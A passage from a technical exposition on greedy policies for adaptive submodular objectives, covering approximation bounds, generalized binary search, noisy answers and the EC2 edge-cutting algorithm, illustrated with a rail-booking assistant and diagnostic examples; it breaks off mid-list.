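Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem improves on Esfandiari and colleagues' bound only when there are very many queries or their costs vary widely. Suppose Q/η is 1,000, every query costs 1, and the best policy asks ten questions on average. Al-Thani and colleagues' bound for the greedy policy is then 316 questions, while Esfandiari and colleagues' is 153 if 1,000 queries are available. Al-Thani and colleagues' bound is the smaller one only when there are more than roughly three billion queries. A system that can ask for a comparison between any two of 100,000 items has that many.

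The greedy policy may do far better than either figure. Al-Thani and colleagues tested it on a toxin database, where the task was to identify one of about 400 toxins by asking about symptoms. They made five versions of the data by filling in missing entries at random. In each version, the average number of questions was within 0.03% of a lower limit that applies to every policy. When they allowed questions about only 15 randomly chosen symptoms out of 79, the average was still within 4% of the limit. For 400 toxins, the theorem guarantees only a factor of about 28.

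### Where the factor of four does not apply

The theorem has stricter conditions than the one for a fixed budget. The value f must depend only on the answers received, never decrease after an answer, and reach the same maximum Q in every realization.

These conditions exclude some natural objectives. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the prior gives one hypothesis, the favourite, a probability of 0.65 and seven others 0.05 each. If the favourite is true, the answers can remove at most 0.35 of the probability, but if one of the others is true, they can remove 0.95. A single quota of 0.95 therefore cannot be reached when the favourite is true. We could make the maximum the same in every case by adding the true hypothesis's probability to f, but f would then depend on something the assistant has not observed. Other methods give logarithmic bounds for identifying a hypothesis under an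 unequal prior.

The theorem does cover some problems with strong correlations, such as the version of the earlier social network problem in which the company sees everyone whom each selected person eventually reaches. If the company wants to reach 1,000 people, the greedy policy's expected cost is at most 32 times the optimum.

### An instance with four items

Al-Thani and colleagues asked whether the factor could be reduced to ln Q. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) showed, with a four-item counterexample, that greedy cannot guarantee even the original factor of 1 + ln Q in general.

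Suppose an assistant needs one of four colleagues, Gita, Hugo, Iris or Jon, to approve a booking. Each is independently absent with probability p = 0.7221, and anyone who is present will approve. The assistant can send three kinds of message, each of which goes to two colleagues and costs 1. It can also use an outside service that always approves but costs 1/(1 − p), or about 3.60. The objective is 0 until the first approval and 1 afterwards, so Q and η are both 1.

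The table gives the expected benefit of each option per unit of cost.

| Option | At the start | After a fails | After c fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: Gita and Hugo | 0.48 | – | 0.28 |
| b: Iris and Jon | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| c: Gita and Iris | 0.48 | 0.28 | – |
| d: outside service | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

No figure rises after a failure, as adaptive submodularity requires. At the start, a, b and c are tied, so the greedy policy may choose c. A slightly lower price for c would make this choice certain.

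Choosing c is a mistake because it overlaps with both of the other messages. If it fails, Gita and Iris are both absent, so a can succeed only through Hugo and b only through Jon. The expected cost from that point is 3.60, whether the assistant goes straight to the outside service or tries the messages first. Since c fails with probability p² ≈ 0.52, the expected cost of the greedy policy is

1 + 0.52 × 3.60 ≈ 2.88.

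The optimal policy starts with a. If a fails, b is as promising as before, because it goes to two different people. Only if both fail does the assistant pay for the outside service. The expected cost after a fails is therefore 1 + 0.52 × 3.60 ≈ 2.88, and the expected cost from the start is

1 + 0.52 × 2.88 ≈ 2.50.

The ratio between the two policies is 1.15. Since ln 1 = 0, both the 2011 factor and its square equal 1. If either bound held, the greedy policy would be optimal, so the instance refutes both. It also meets the stronger conditions that Golovin and Krause added in 2017. It does not contradict Hellerstein and colleagues' theorem, because the replies to the messages are correlated. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find a larger instance, also with Q = 1, in which the ratio is at least 1.3.

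If we write the greedy policy's true factor as a constant times 1 + ln(Q/η), the constant must lie between 1.3 and 4. The squared bound fails only when Q/η is small. Once Q/η exceeds e³ (about 20), (1 + ln(Q/η))² is larger than 4(1 + ln(Q/η)), so the squared bound follows from Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem wherever that theorem applies.

### Long runs and early progress

A policy that asks few questions on average can still have a small chance of asking very many. Suppose one policy asks a single question 99.9% of the time and 1,000 questions otherwise, while another always asks ten. The first has the lower average, about 2 against 10, but its average squared number of questions is higher, about 1,001 against 100. Squaring the number of questions, or raising it to a higher power p, gives more weight to the long runs.

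Al-Thani and colleagues prove that, for every p ≥ 1, the average of the greedy policy's cost raised to the power p is at most

(p + 1)^(p+1) × (1 + ln(Q/η))^p

times the lowest possible. For p = 1, this is the factor of four again. For p = 2, the constant is 27, but it applies to squared costs, and taking the square root reduces it to about 5.2. The greedy policy does not need to know p, so a designer who cares about long runs can use the same policy as one who cares only about the average. The optimal policy may be different for each p.

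The proof also extends to several objectives at once, such as when one series of questions must settle several issues, each as early as possible. At each step, the policy adds up the expected share of each unfinished objective's remaining gap that a question would close, and picks the question with the largest total per unit of cost. The sum of the expected times at which the objectives reach their quotas is at most 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) times the optimum.

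Golovin and Krause studied another measure, the min-sum cost, which rewards partial progress. It sums the value still missing at each step, rather than counting each question in full until the goal is reached. For the rail passenger, the missing value is 7/8 before any questions, 3/8 after one even split, 1/8 after two and zero after three, so the min-sum cost is 11/8. For any adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular objective, the greedy policy's min-sum cost is at most four times the optimum.

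This factor contains no logarithm, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller one unless P = NP. It also doesn't depend on Q or η, but that doesn't mean the policy finishes sooner. If a policy quickly removes 99% of the probability and then takes 50 more questions to remove the rest, those 50 questions add at most 0.5 to the min-sum objective. The min-sum bound therefore suits a system that may have to stop at any time, while a system that must be certain before it acts needs one of the bounds on total cost.

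The table lists the bounds on the greedy policy for adaptive submodular objectives. Here n is the number of queries and δ is the probability of the least likely realization.

| What the policy should minimize | Greedy is within a factor of | Further assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 + ln(Q/η) | Independent answers; f monotone and submodular in the items and their states | Hellerstein and colleagues |
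| Expected cost | 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) | f depends only on the answers received, never falls, and has the same maximum in every realization | Al-Thani and colleagues |
| Expected number of questions | About ln(nQ/η) | f depends only on the answers received, never falls on average, and has the same maximum in every realization | Esfandiari and colleagues |
| Average of cost to the power p | (p + 1)^(p+1) × (1 + ln(Q/η))^p | Same as for 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) | Al-Thani and colleagues |
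| Worst-case number of questions | 1 + ln(Q/(δη)) | f never falls on average | Golovin and Krause |
| Min-sum cost | 4 | f never falls on average | Golovin and Krause |

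## Binary search over hypotheses when answers are reliable

If every answer is correct, each one eliminates the hypotheses inconsistent with it, and the remaining hypotheses form the version space. Generalized binary search greedily chooses the query that splits the probability of the version space most evenly. When the hypotheses are positions in a sorted list, this is ordinary binary search. Several researchers discovered the general rule independently, starting in the 1970s, and its guarantees are older than the theory of adaptive submodularity.

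### Eight hypotheses and four questions

Suppose the rail assistant knows from past bookings that some tastes are more common than others:

| The passenger likes | Prior |
|---|---|
| Morning, window, fast | 0.05 |
| Morning, window, scenic | 0.15 |
| Morning, aisle, fast | 0.15 |
| Evening, window, fast | 0.15 |
| Morning, aisle, scenic | 0.10 |
| Evening, window, scenic | 0.10 |
| Evening, aisle, fast | 0.10 |
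| Evening, aisle, scenic | 0.20 |

The assistant can ask about time, seat or route. It can also offer two bundles, a fast morning journey in a window seat or a scenic evening journey in an aisle seat. A passenger picks the first bundle if it satisfies at least two of their three preferences.

The time, seat and route questions each split the probability 0.45 to 0.55. The bundle question splits it exactly in half, so generalized binary search selects it first. If the passenger picks the first bundle, the first four hypotheses in the table remain, and each of the other questions can only separate one of them from the other three. The same happens if the passenger picks the second bundle. The assistant finishes after two questions with probability 0.25, after three with probability 0.25 and after four with probability 0.5, which is 3.25 questions on average.

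Asking about time, seat and route in turn always takes three questions, and no other tree built from these four questions has a lower average. The greedy rule averages a quarter of a question more because it does not account for how well the other questions can split the hypotheses that remain after the bundle question.

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so the average number of questions cannot be less than the entropy of the prior, which is 2.91 bits here, whatever questions are available. Huffman coding, which finds the best tree when every possible split is available, gives a slightly tighter limit of 2.95 for this prior. Al-Thani and colleagues measured the greedy policy against the Huffman limit on the toxin data.

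### Why the removed probability can only fall

Generalized binary search is the greedy policy for maximizing the total prior probability of the hypotheses removed. As shown earlier, a yes-or-no question that splits the version space into parts with prior probabilities a and b has an expected benefit of 2ab/(a + b), which cannot increase as answers remove hypotheses from either part. The objective is therefore adaptive submodular under any prior.

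For questions with more than two answers, Guillory and Bilmes (2009), in *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs*, prove this by removing one hypothesis at a time. Let the version space have total probability S, and let the hypotheses that predict answer j have probability S_j. The expected benefit is the sum over all answers of

S_j × (S − S_j) / S.

Removing a hypothesis of probability m lowers S by m. It also lowers one of the two factors in each term's numerator by m, which is S_j if the hypothesis predicted answer j and S − S_j otherwise. Subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction that is at most 1 cannot increase it, so no term increases.

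With reliable yes-or-no answers, information gain leads to the same questions. Let q be the probability of "yes". Someone who knew the true hypothesis would also know the answer, so the information gain is simply the entropy of the answer,

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A question is expected to remove a share 2q(1 − q) of the version space. Both this share and the information gain are zero when q is 0 or 1, rise towards q = 1/2, and are symmetric around it, so they rank the available questions identically. Information gain is not adaptive submodular, but an assistant that maximizes it asks the same questions as generalized binary search and so has the same guarantees.

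The two rules can lead to different choices when questions have different costs. Suppose one question splits the probability evenly and costs 1, and another splits it 10 to 90 and costs 0.4. Per unit of cost, the even split removes more probability on average (0.5 against 0.45), but the uneven split provides more information (1.17 bits against 1). The choices can also differ when questions have more than two answers. A question with four answers of probability 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 provides 1.36 bits, more than any yes-or-no question, but removes 0.48 of the probability on average, less than the 0.5 removed by an even yes-or-no split.

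### Bounds on the number of questions

The previous section's theorem on expected cost applies directly when all hypotheses are equally likely. With |H| hypotheses, the goal is to remove 1 − 1/|H| of the probability, and the smallest gap that can remain is 1/|H|. Al-Thani and colleagues therefore obtain a factor of 4(1 + ln(|H| − 1)). The theorem does not cover this objective under an unequal prior, as the example of the favourite hypothesis showed.

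Dasgupta had already found a bound for unequal priors in 2004. If p_min is the smallest prior probability, generalized binary search asks at most 4 ln(1/p_min) times as many questions on average as the best tree. Guillory and Bilmes extended his method to questions with different costs and more than two answers, which raised the constant from 4 to 12.

Their argument starts from the best tree for the current version space. Rescale the probabilities p of the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1, and let C be the tree's expected number of questions. By the time the tree has identified the true hypothesis, it has removed all the others, whose average total probability is 1 − Σp². By adaptive submodularity, each of its questions removes at most as much on average as the best available question would remove now. Some question must therefore remove at least

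(1 − Σp²) / C.

In the rail example, Σp² is 0.14 and C is 3, so at least one question must remove 0.29 or more, and the bundle question removes 0.5.

When Σp² is at most 1/2, the greedy question removes at least a fraction 1/(2C) of the version space on average. If the version space shrank at exactly this rate, it would take about 2C ln(1/p_min) questions to fall from 1 to p_min, which is where the logarithm comes from. When Σp² exceeds 1/2, one hypothesis has more than half the probability, and the proof uses a separate argument to show that the greedy policy eliminates the other hypotheses quickly enough.

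For equally likely hypotheses, Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, proved a bound that improves as the problem gets harder. If the best tree asks C questions on average, generalized binary search is within a factor of

6 × log |H| / log C.

If C is the square root of |H|, for example, the factor is 12 however many hypotheses there are.

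The proof computes the expected number of questions by adding up the probability of reaching each node of the greedy tree, treating even and uneven splits separately. Even splits provide a lot of information, and the answers can provide only log₂ |H| bits in total, so there cannot be many even splits on average. A run of uneven splits removes small groups of hypotheses one after another, which resembles the problem of covering a list of items as early as possible. For that problem, greedy choice is within a factor of four of the best.

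The table compares the bounds for 1,024 equally likely hypotheses.

| Source | Factor for 1,024 hypotheses | Prior | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta | 27.7 | Any | Two answers, equal costs |
| Guillory and Bilmes | 83.2 | Any | Any number of answers, any costs |
| Al-Thani and colleagues | 31.7 | Uniform | Any number of answers, any costs |
| Li and colleagues | 18.1 if C = 10; 9.0 if C = 100 | Uniform | Any number of answers, equal costs |

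Even the best of these guarantees is weak. With 1,024 hypotheses and yes-or-no questions, C is at least 10, so a factor of 18.1 would allow at least 181 questions.

### How greedy choice loses a logarithmic factor

Suppose a doctor is almost certain that a patient has a common illness, but 1,022 rare illnesses would cause the same symptoms. Each rare illness has a prior probability of one in a billion. Each test is positive for some of the rare illnesses and negative for all other illnesses. To confirm the common illness, the doctor needs negative results from tests that together cover all the rare ones.

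Two broad tests cover 511 rare illnesses each, with no overlap. Nine other tests, which don't overlap one another, cover 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 2 of these illnesses, with half from each broad group. Another 1,022 tests each detect a single rare illness.

Because the common illness has nearly all the probability, the most even split is the one that covers the most rare illnesses. Generalized binary search therefore starts with the test that covers 512 of them. If the result is negative, 255 illnesses remain in each broad group, and the next test covers 256. The policy continues like this and uses nine tests, although the two broad ones would be enough. Rare illnesses barely affect the average because the chance that the patient has one is about one in a million. Each doubling of the number of rare illnesses adds about one test to the greedy policy and none to the best one, so the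 loss grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

No efficient algorithm can avoid a loss of this order in general. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best tree is NP-hard. Chakaravarthy and co-authors later showed that, when the priors are unequal, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than log |H|. Their proof, like the medical example, uses the link between confirming one hypothesis and covering a list of items.

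For equally likely hypotheses, the picture is less settled. Chakaravarthy and co-authors proved that guaranteeing any factor below 4 is NP-hard, which leaves a gap between 4 and the greedy bound. Li and colleagues showed that this gap cannot be closed by proving that greedy choice does better than their formula. For large |H| and any C between log₂ |H| and |H|, they constructed problems where the best tree needs at most 8C questions and generalized binary search needs at least

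C × log |H| / (16 × log C).

This matches their upper bound up to a constant. However, the constant is so large that the construction guarantees a loss only when there are more than about 2^1,300 hypotheses. The result is therefore not evidence that greedy choice does badly on problems of realistic size.

Li and colleagues also found a slower algorithm that achieves a constant factor. It first builds the greedy tree. If that tree needs many queries on average, log C is large enough that the greedy bound is already good. Otherwise, the algorithm searches exhaustively for the best top part of the tree and repeats the procedure on the remaining hypotheses. It can guarantee a factor of about 18 in time that grows roughly as 2^(√|H|), which is too slow for practical use with many hypotheses. But its existence implies that, under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the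 difficulty of logic problems, achieving a factor that grows with |H| cannot be NP-hard when the prior is uniform.

### Very small priors

Dasgupta's bound depends on the smallest prior, and very unlikely hypotheses can make the greedy policy choose poor queries. Suppose there are 100 rare illnesses in 50 pairs. Each illness in the first pair has a prior of 1 in 100,000, and each later pair is ten times rarer than the one before. One broad test covers the first illness in every pair, another covers the second illness in every pair, and 50 narrow tests cover one pair each.

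The narrow test for the first pair covers a probability of 2 in 100,000, while a broad test covers only 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or about 1.11 in 100,000. Generalized binary search therefore chooses the narrow test. After each negative result, it does the same with the next pair, through all 50, although the two broad tests would have been enough. The loss here grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, not its logarithm. The smallest prior is 10^−54, so Dasgupta's factor is 497.

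Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom proposed fixing this in 1999 by raising very small priors before running the algorithm. Golovin and Krause's version raises every prior below 1/|H|² to 1/|H|², then rescales all the priors to add up to 1. In the example, this makes all 100 rare illnesses equally likely. A broad test now covers 50 of them and a narrow test only 2, so the greedy policy chooses the two broad tests.

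Rounding raises the expected number of questions by at most one, because it adds at most 1/|H| to the total probability of the rare hypotheses, and a policy that eliminates at least one hypothesis with each question never asks more than |H| questions. It also reduces the logarithm in Dasgupta's bound to at most about 2 ln |H|. With 101 hypotheses, the bound's factor drops from 497 to about 37, although it now applies to the best policy's average plus one.

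If questions differ in cost, identifying a rare hypothesis may take the most expensive ones, so the system has to round more finely. Guillory and Bilmes proved that the factor is then at most

108 × ln(|H| × c_max / c_min),

where c_max and c_min are the largest and smallest costs. They asked whether any algorithm could avoid dependence on both the prior and the costs. Gupta, Nagarajan and Ravi found one in 2010 while studying an adaptive version of the travelling salesman problem. Its factor is of order log |H| for any prior and any costs, which is the best possible order, but Golovin and Krause describe it as more complex than the greedy policy.

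### When about log |H| questions are enough

An approximation ratio bounds the number of questions only relative to the best tree, which may itself be very deep. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives conditions under which generalized binary search needs only a constant times log |H| questions, even in the worst case. Any method needs at least log₂ |H| yes-or-no questions in the worst case, so this is optimal up to the constant.

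His first condition concerns how similar the queries are to each other. Two queries are k-neighbours if at most k hypotheses predict different answers to them, counting a hypothesis and its exact opposite as one. The problem is k-neighborly if a chain of k-neighbours connects every query to every other. The second condition uses the coherence parameter c*, which is small if queries can be chosen at random so that every hypothesis predicts "yes" close to half the time, and 0 if they can be chosen so that every hypothesis does so exactly half the time.

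Suppose c* is 0 and no query splits the remaining hypotheses at all evenly. There must then be one query to which a large majority answers "yes" and another to which a large majority answers "no". Somewhere along the chain between them, the majority switches from one side to the other in a single step. Since only k hypotheses can change their answer in that step, a large swing is possible only if few hypotheses remain. As long as there are many, some query must divide them fairly evenly. Nowak's theorem turns this into a worst-case limit of

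log |H| / log(1/λ), where λ is the larger of (1 + c*)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2),

rounded up to a whole number.

Linear utilities meet both conditions if the system can ask for any comparison it likes. A linear utility gives each attribute of an option a weight and adds up the results. When a person compares options x and y, the answer depends only on the weights and on the difference x − y. Swapping the two options reverses every hypothesis's answer, so asking a comparison and its reverse with equal probability gives c* = 0. If we gradually turn the difference x − y towards any other direction, the hypotheses change their answers one at a time, so k = 1. The theorem then gives λ = 2/3 and a limit of about

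1.71 × log₂ |H|

questions, or 18 for 1,024 hypotheses. The number of attributes matters only through |H|. If each weight can take ten values, every extra attribute multiplies |H| by ten and adds about 5.7 questions to the limit.

Real systems often have a fixed catalogue of options, so the direction of the difference between two options cannot change gradually. Moving from one available comparison to the next may change the answers of many hypotheses at once, which makes k large. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives examples in which k grows at least as fast as the square root of |H|. With 1,024 hypotheses and k = 32, Nowak's limit is 233 questions. The paper describes the limit as very loose in such cases and proposes replacing the k-neighborly condition with a different one, called split-neighborly.

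The number of questions needed also depends on their form. Suppose that, instead of asking for comparisons, the assistant shows the passenger one journey at a time and asks whether it is acceptable. There are ten tastes with two possibilities each, and the passenger accepts a journey only if it satisfies all ten. Each of the 1,024 hypotheses then accepts exactly one journey, so a refusal eliminates only one hypothesis, and any policy may need 1,023 questions. Nowak shows that with linear utilities, when the person judges single options against a threshold and the attributes have a limited range, the worst case can grow like 2^d, where d is the number of attributes. Comparisons that vary one attribute at a time would identify the same passenger's tastes in ten questions.

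## Cutting links between classes when answers are noisy

If a passenger who likes mornings answers "evening" by mistake, generalized binary search permanently discards the true hypothesis. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the passenger answers the departure-time question incorrectly 27% of the time. If the seat and route questions are equally unreliable, the true hypothesis survives all three questions only 39% of the time.

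The remedy depends on what would happen if the assistant asked the same question again.

### Errors that repetition removes

Noise is fresh if each repetition of a question has an independent chance of error. The assistant can then ask each question several times and take the majority answer. To get all three tastes right with 95% probability, it has to ask each question 19 times (57 in total) if the error rate is 27%, while three times each is enough if the error rate is 5%.

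In general, with N questions, an error rate of ε and an accepted failure probability of δ,

2 ln(N/δ) / (1 − 2ε)²

repetitions of each question are always enough, by Hoeffding's inequality. The cost rises steeply as answers approach coin tosses, because 1 − 2ε approaches zero. It also rises slowly with the number of questions, since every majority has to be right. With 18 questions instead of three, each one needs 33 repetitions at the 27% error rate.

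The algorithm in Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* (2009) keeps a weight for every hypothesis instead of repeating each question and taking a majority vote. It selects the question that splits the total weight most evenly. After each answer, it multiplies the weights of the hypotheses that match the answer by, for example, 0.7 and the others by 0.3, then rescales all the weights. If a wrong answer lowers the true hypothesis's weight, later answers can raise it again. Under geometric conditions like those for reliable answers, the number of questions still grows in proportion to log |H|, whereas repeating every question adds a factor of about log log |H|.

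### Errors that repeat

Repeating a question doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, call this persistent noise and contrast it with measurement error, which is often independent from one measurement to the next. A passenger who misunderstands a question may misunderstand it again, and one who remembers the first answer may repeat it. If an assistant hears "evening" 19 times and treats the errors as independent, it will put the odds against a mistake at more than 100 million to one. If the noise is persistent, the probability of a mistake is still 27%.

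Persistent noise is more general than fresh noise. As Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes*, a policy can represent fresh noise by treating each repetition of a question as a separate question with its own persistent answer.

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) turn a problem with persistent noise into one with reliable answers. The policy tries to identify the realization, which includes any mistaken answers, rather than the true hypothesis directly. Each answer then rules out realizations with certainty. Each hypothesis becomes an equivalence class containing all the realizations it could produce, and the policy can stop once only one class remains.

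For example, suppose the assistant can ask nine comparison questions, three about each taste, and the passenger answers exactly one wrong, with each question equally likely to be the one missed. Each of the eight hypotheses produces nine realizations, one per possible mistake, so there are 72 realizations in eight classes. Any two hypotheses differ on at least three correct answers, so one mistake under each cannot make their answers identical.

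The assistant can ask two questions about each taste in turn. If the answers agree, both are right. If they disagree, a third question shows which is right, and all other answers must be correct. This takes six questions on average. When all three pairs agree, the mistake is in one of the three questions the assistant has not asked. Finding it could take two more questions but would not change the booking. A policy designed to identify the exact realization would still include those questions.

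If any number of answers can be wrong, even the full set may not reveal the truth. In that case, Golovin and colleagues put two realizations in the same class if someone who saw all the answers would make the same decision in both. The policy aims to reach that decision with fewer questions, but it cannot do better than the full questionnaire. Suppose each of the nine answers is wrong with probability 0.27, independently of the others. The best decision from all nine is then to go by the majority on each taste, which gets all three tastes right only 55% of the time.

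### How EC2 scores a question

Golovin and colleagues' algorithm, equivalence-class edge cutting or EC2, draws a link between every two hypotheses that belong to different classes. In a noisy problem, these hypotheses are the realizations. The weight of a link is the product of the two prior probabilities,

w(h, h′) = P(h) × P(h′).

An answer cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses the link joins. EC2 always selects the question whose answer cuts the most weight on average per unit of cost. It stops when no links are left, because all the remaining hypotheses then belong to one class.

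Suppose a passenger prefers either mornings or evenings and either window or aisle seats, which gives four equally likely hypotheses. The passenger has already chosen a train, so the assistant only needs to know which kind of seat to book. The two window hypotheses therefore form one class and the two aisle hypotheses form the other. Four links join the classes, each with a weight of 1/16.

The seat question eliminates a whole class, so it cuts all four links, which have a total weight of 4/16. The question about departure times leaves one window hypothesis and one aisle hypothesis, so the link between them remains and the question cuts a weight of 3/16. Generalized binary search scores the two questions equally because each removes half the probability.

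EC2 gives so much credit to an irrelevant question because it never rescales the weights. When an answer removes half the probability from every class, each class has half its former weight, so the total weight of the links between classes falls to a quarter.

### When one answer means nothing without another

That credit is useful when two questions are informative only as a pair. Priya and Tom are travelling together, and each prefers a window or an aisle seat with equal probability, independently of the other. The assistant should book two adjacent seats if their tastes differ, and one seat behind the other if their tastes match. The classes are now "same" and "different", and the correct class is the exclusive-or of the two tastes.

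The assistant learns nothing about the class from Priya's answer alone or from Tom's alone. Both classes remain equally likely after either answer, but the two answers together determine the class. A third question is whether both of them want window seats. The table compares the scores for this booking and the previous one.

| Booking and question | Probability removed | Information about the class | Link weight cut |
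|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger: seat | 0.50 | 1 bit | 4/16 |
| One passenger: departure time | 0.50 | 0 bits | 3/16 |
| Couple: Priya's taste | 0.50 | 0 bits | 3/16 |
| Couple: do both want windows? | 0.38 | 0.31 bits | 2.5/16 |

For the couple, a policy that greedily maximizes information about the class would select the question of whether both want windows, and would need 2.25 questions on average. EC2 selects the question about Priya's taste and then the one about Tom's, and always finishes in two. But EC2 gives the question about Priya's taste the same score as the one about the irrelevant departure time, because the score doesn't account for whether another question will make the answer useful. EC2 selects the right question for the single passenger only because the seat question scores even higher.

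### How badly the other rules can do

The loss in the couple's booking is small, but Golovin and colleagues constructed problems where it is not.

Their example for generalized binary search corresponds to a train with one of 1,000 equally likely faults, which the company must withdraw only if the fault is in the brakes. Each test detects only one fault. The best policy tests the brakes and stops. Binary search ranks all the tests equally, since each separates one fault from 999, so it may test the brakes last. It then needs about 500 tests on average, or n/2 times the optimum for n hypotheses. If the brake fault were slightly less likely than the others, binary search would always test the brakes last. EC2 tests them first, because that test cuts 500 times as much weight as any other.

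Information gain about the class avoids this mistake but fails on a larger version of the couple's problem. There are 1,024 classes, numbered with ten binary digits, and each contains two hypotheses that differ only in a hidden bit, the key. The policy can ask for the key, whether a particular digit of the class number equals the key, or whether the class has a particular number.

Asking for the key and then about the ten digits identifies the class in 11 questions. However, the first of these questions, whichever it is, provides no information about the class. Guessing a number provides a little, so information gain guesses one class after another and needs at least 512 questions on average. For n hypotheses in a problem of this kind, the ratio to the optimum is at least

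n / (4 log₂ n),

or about 47 for the 2,048 hypotheses here. The same lower bound applies to choosing the question that most reduces the expected loss from the final decision, a rule known as the value of information. More generally, Golovin and colleagues prove it for every greedy rule that scores a question only by how it would change the probabilities of the classes. EC2 is not such a rule. It starts with the key or one of the digit questions, any of which cuts three quarters of the link weight, and finishes in 11 questions.

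### Why the benefit of a question never rises

Golovin and colleagues prove that the weight of the cut links is adaptive submodular. A question's expected benefit is the expected weight of the links it cuts. The question is certain to cut a link if the hypotheses at the link's two ends predict different answers. If they predict the same answer, it cuts the link only when the person gives a different one. In the single passenger's booking, the question about departure times is certain to cut two links and cuts each of the other two with probability 1/2, so its total expected benefit is 3/16.

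Because answers only remove hypotheses, it is enough to show that removing a hypothesis never increases a question's benefit. Removing a hypothesis that predicts "morning" makes the answer "evening" more likely, which raises the chance of cutting links between other hypotheses that predict "morning". But it also removes that hypothesis's own links, so the question can no longer cut them, and the proof shows that this loss is always at least as large as the gain.

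This argument assumes equal priors. To extend it, Golovin and colleagues split a hypothesis that has three times the prior of another into three identical copies. The number of links between the copies of two hypotheses is then proportional to the product of their priors, so EC2 uses that product as the weight.

### What remains of the original bound

Golovin and colleagues stated that EC2's expected cost is at most

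2 ln(1/p_min) + 1

times the optimum, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. They derived this from the general factor 1 + ln(Q/η). The total weight Q of all links is at most 1. An unfinished policy has at least one link left, with a weight of at least p_min², so Q/η is at most 1/p_min².

Golovin and Krause later withdrew the general factor, which, as Jia and colleagues note, left the bound for EC2 without a proof as well. Harris and Nagarajan's counterexample uses a different objective, so it does not disprove the bound for EC2.

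A weaker bound with the same logarithm follows from the theorem of Al-Thani and colleagues, who proved the factor 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) under stricter conditions. EC2 meets each of them:

- The weight cut so far depends only on the answers received, since these determine which hypotheses remain.
- It never falls, because no answer restores a link.
- It reaches the same maximum in every realization, because the complete set of answers leaves only one class, and hypotheses in the same class have no links between them.
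- It is adaptive submodular, by the proof above.

With the same values of Q and η, EC2's expected cost is therefore at most

4 × (1 + 2 ln(1/p_min))

times the optimum. This is a derivation from the two papers, not a theorem stated in either.

Generalized binary search fails the third condition when priors are unequal, but EC2 meets it even when the goal is to identify a single hypothesis. In that case, each hypothesis forms its own class, and the derived bound covers any priors, costs and number of answers. If the smallest prior is 1/1,024, the bound's factor is 59, compared with 83 from Guillory and Bilmes's theorem for binary search.

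Jia and colleagues list two other ways to repair the result. A theorem by Esfandiari and colleagues gives EC2 a factor of order log(n/p_min), where n is the number of available questions. A separate algorithm by Cicalese and co-authors achieves a factor of order log m for m hypotheses, but only when very few answers are noisy.

None of these repairs helps much when every answer can be wrong. The smallest probability in the formula is then the probability of the least likely combination of a hypothesis and a set of mistakes. With eight equally likely hypotheses and 20 questions, each answered wrongly with probability 0.27, this is 0.27^20 / 8. The derived factor is about 230, even though there are only 20 questions to ask.

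### Too many realizations to list

Large classes also make EC2 slow. With 20 questions that may each go wrong, every hypothesis has more than a million possible realizations. Golovin and colleagues reduced the work for each question so that it grows with the number of realizations and not with the number of pairs. If W_i is the remaining probability of class i, the total weight of the links is

½ × [(Σ W_i)² − Σ W_i²],

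so the program does not need to examine the links one by one. It still has to keep track of all the realizations.

The faster approximation, EffECXtive, uses only the current probability P_i of each class and selects the question with the largest expected increase in Σ P_i². This sum is 1 when one class is certain and smaller when the probability is spread out. Scoring a question takes one Bayesian update for each possible answer.

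This speed has a drawback. Unlike EC2, EffECXtive rescales probabilities to add up to 1, so it correctly gives the single passenger's departure time a score of zero, but it also gives zero to Priya's taste. EffECXtive scores questions only by the probabilities of the classes, so Golovin and colleagues' lower bound of n/(4 log₂ n) applies to it, though they do not draw this conclusion in the paper.

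Jia and colleagues keep a guarantee by restricting the form of the noise. In their model, each hypothesis predicts a definite answer to some questions and a coin toss for the others, and the policy has access to which are which. For example, a passenger who does not care about seats might answer the seat question at random but stick to that answer if asked again. Any two hypotheses must predict definite, different answers to at least one question, so the true one can always be identified with certainty.

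Under the EC2 approach, a hypothesis with 30 coin tosses would need about a billion realizations. Jia and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing them and has an approximation ratio of order

min(c, r) + log m,

where c is the largest number of coin-toss questions for any hypothesis, r is the largest number of coin-toss hypotheses for any question, and m is the number of hypotheses. The guarantee weakens gradually as noise increases. When almost all answers are coin tosses, it becomes logarithmic again for a different algorithm. Each question then has so few definite answers that even the best policy needs many questions, which leaves the algorithm time to check the most probable hypotheses one by one.

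In tests on synthetic data and on identifying toxic chemicals, the adaptive algorithm's cost was typically within 20% of an information-theoretic lower bound.

### Weakening links instead of cutting them

Chen and colleagues accept a small probability δ of choosing the wrong class instead of requiring certainty. In their model, a hidden cause determines the class and the correct answers. Each answer then has its own chance of being wrong, and these errors are independent and persist when a question is repeated. Answers from people in the same class can be correlated because those people may share a cause.

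When answers are noisy, no single answer rules out a cause, so links have to weaken gradually. Chen and colleagues show that the obvious method, which multiplies the weight of each link by the probability of the answer under each of the two causes it connects, can go wrong. Their example has three causes with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The first two belong to one class and the third to the other, so the two links have a total weight of 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24.

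- A coin toss, which has nothing to do with the cause, has probability 1/2 under every cause. It multiplies each link by 1/4 and so removes 0.18.
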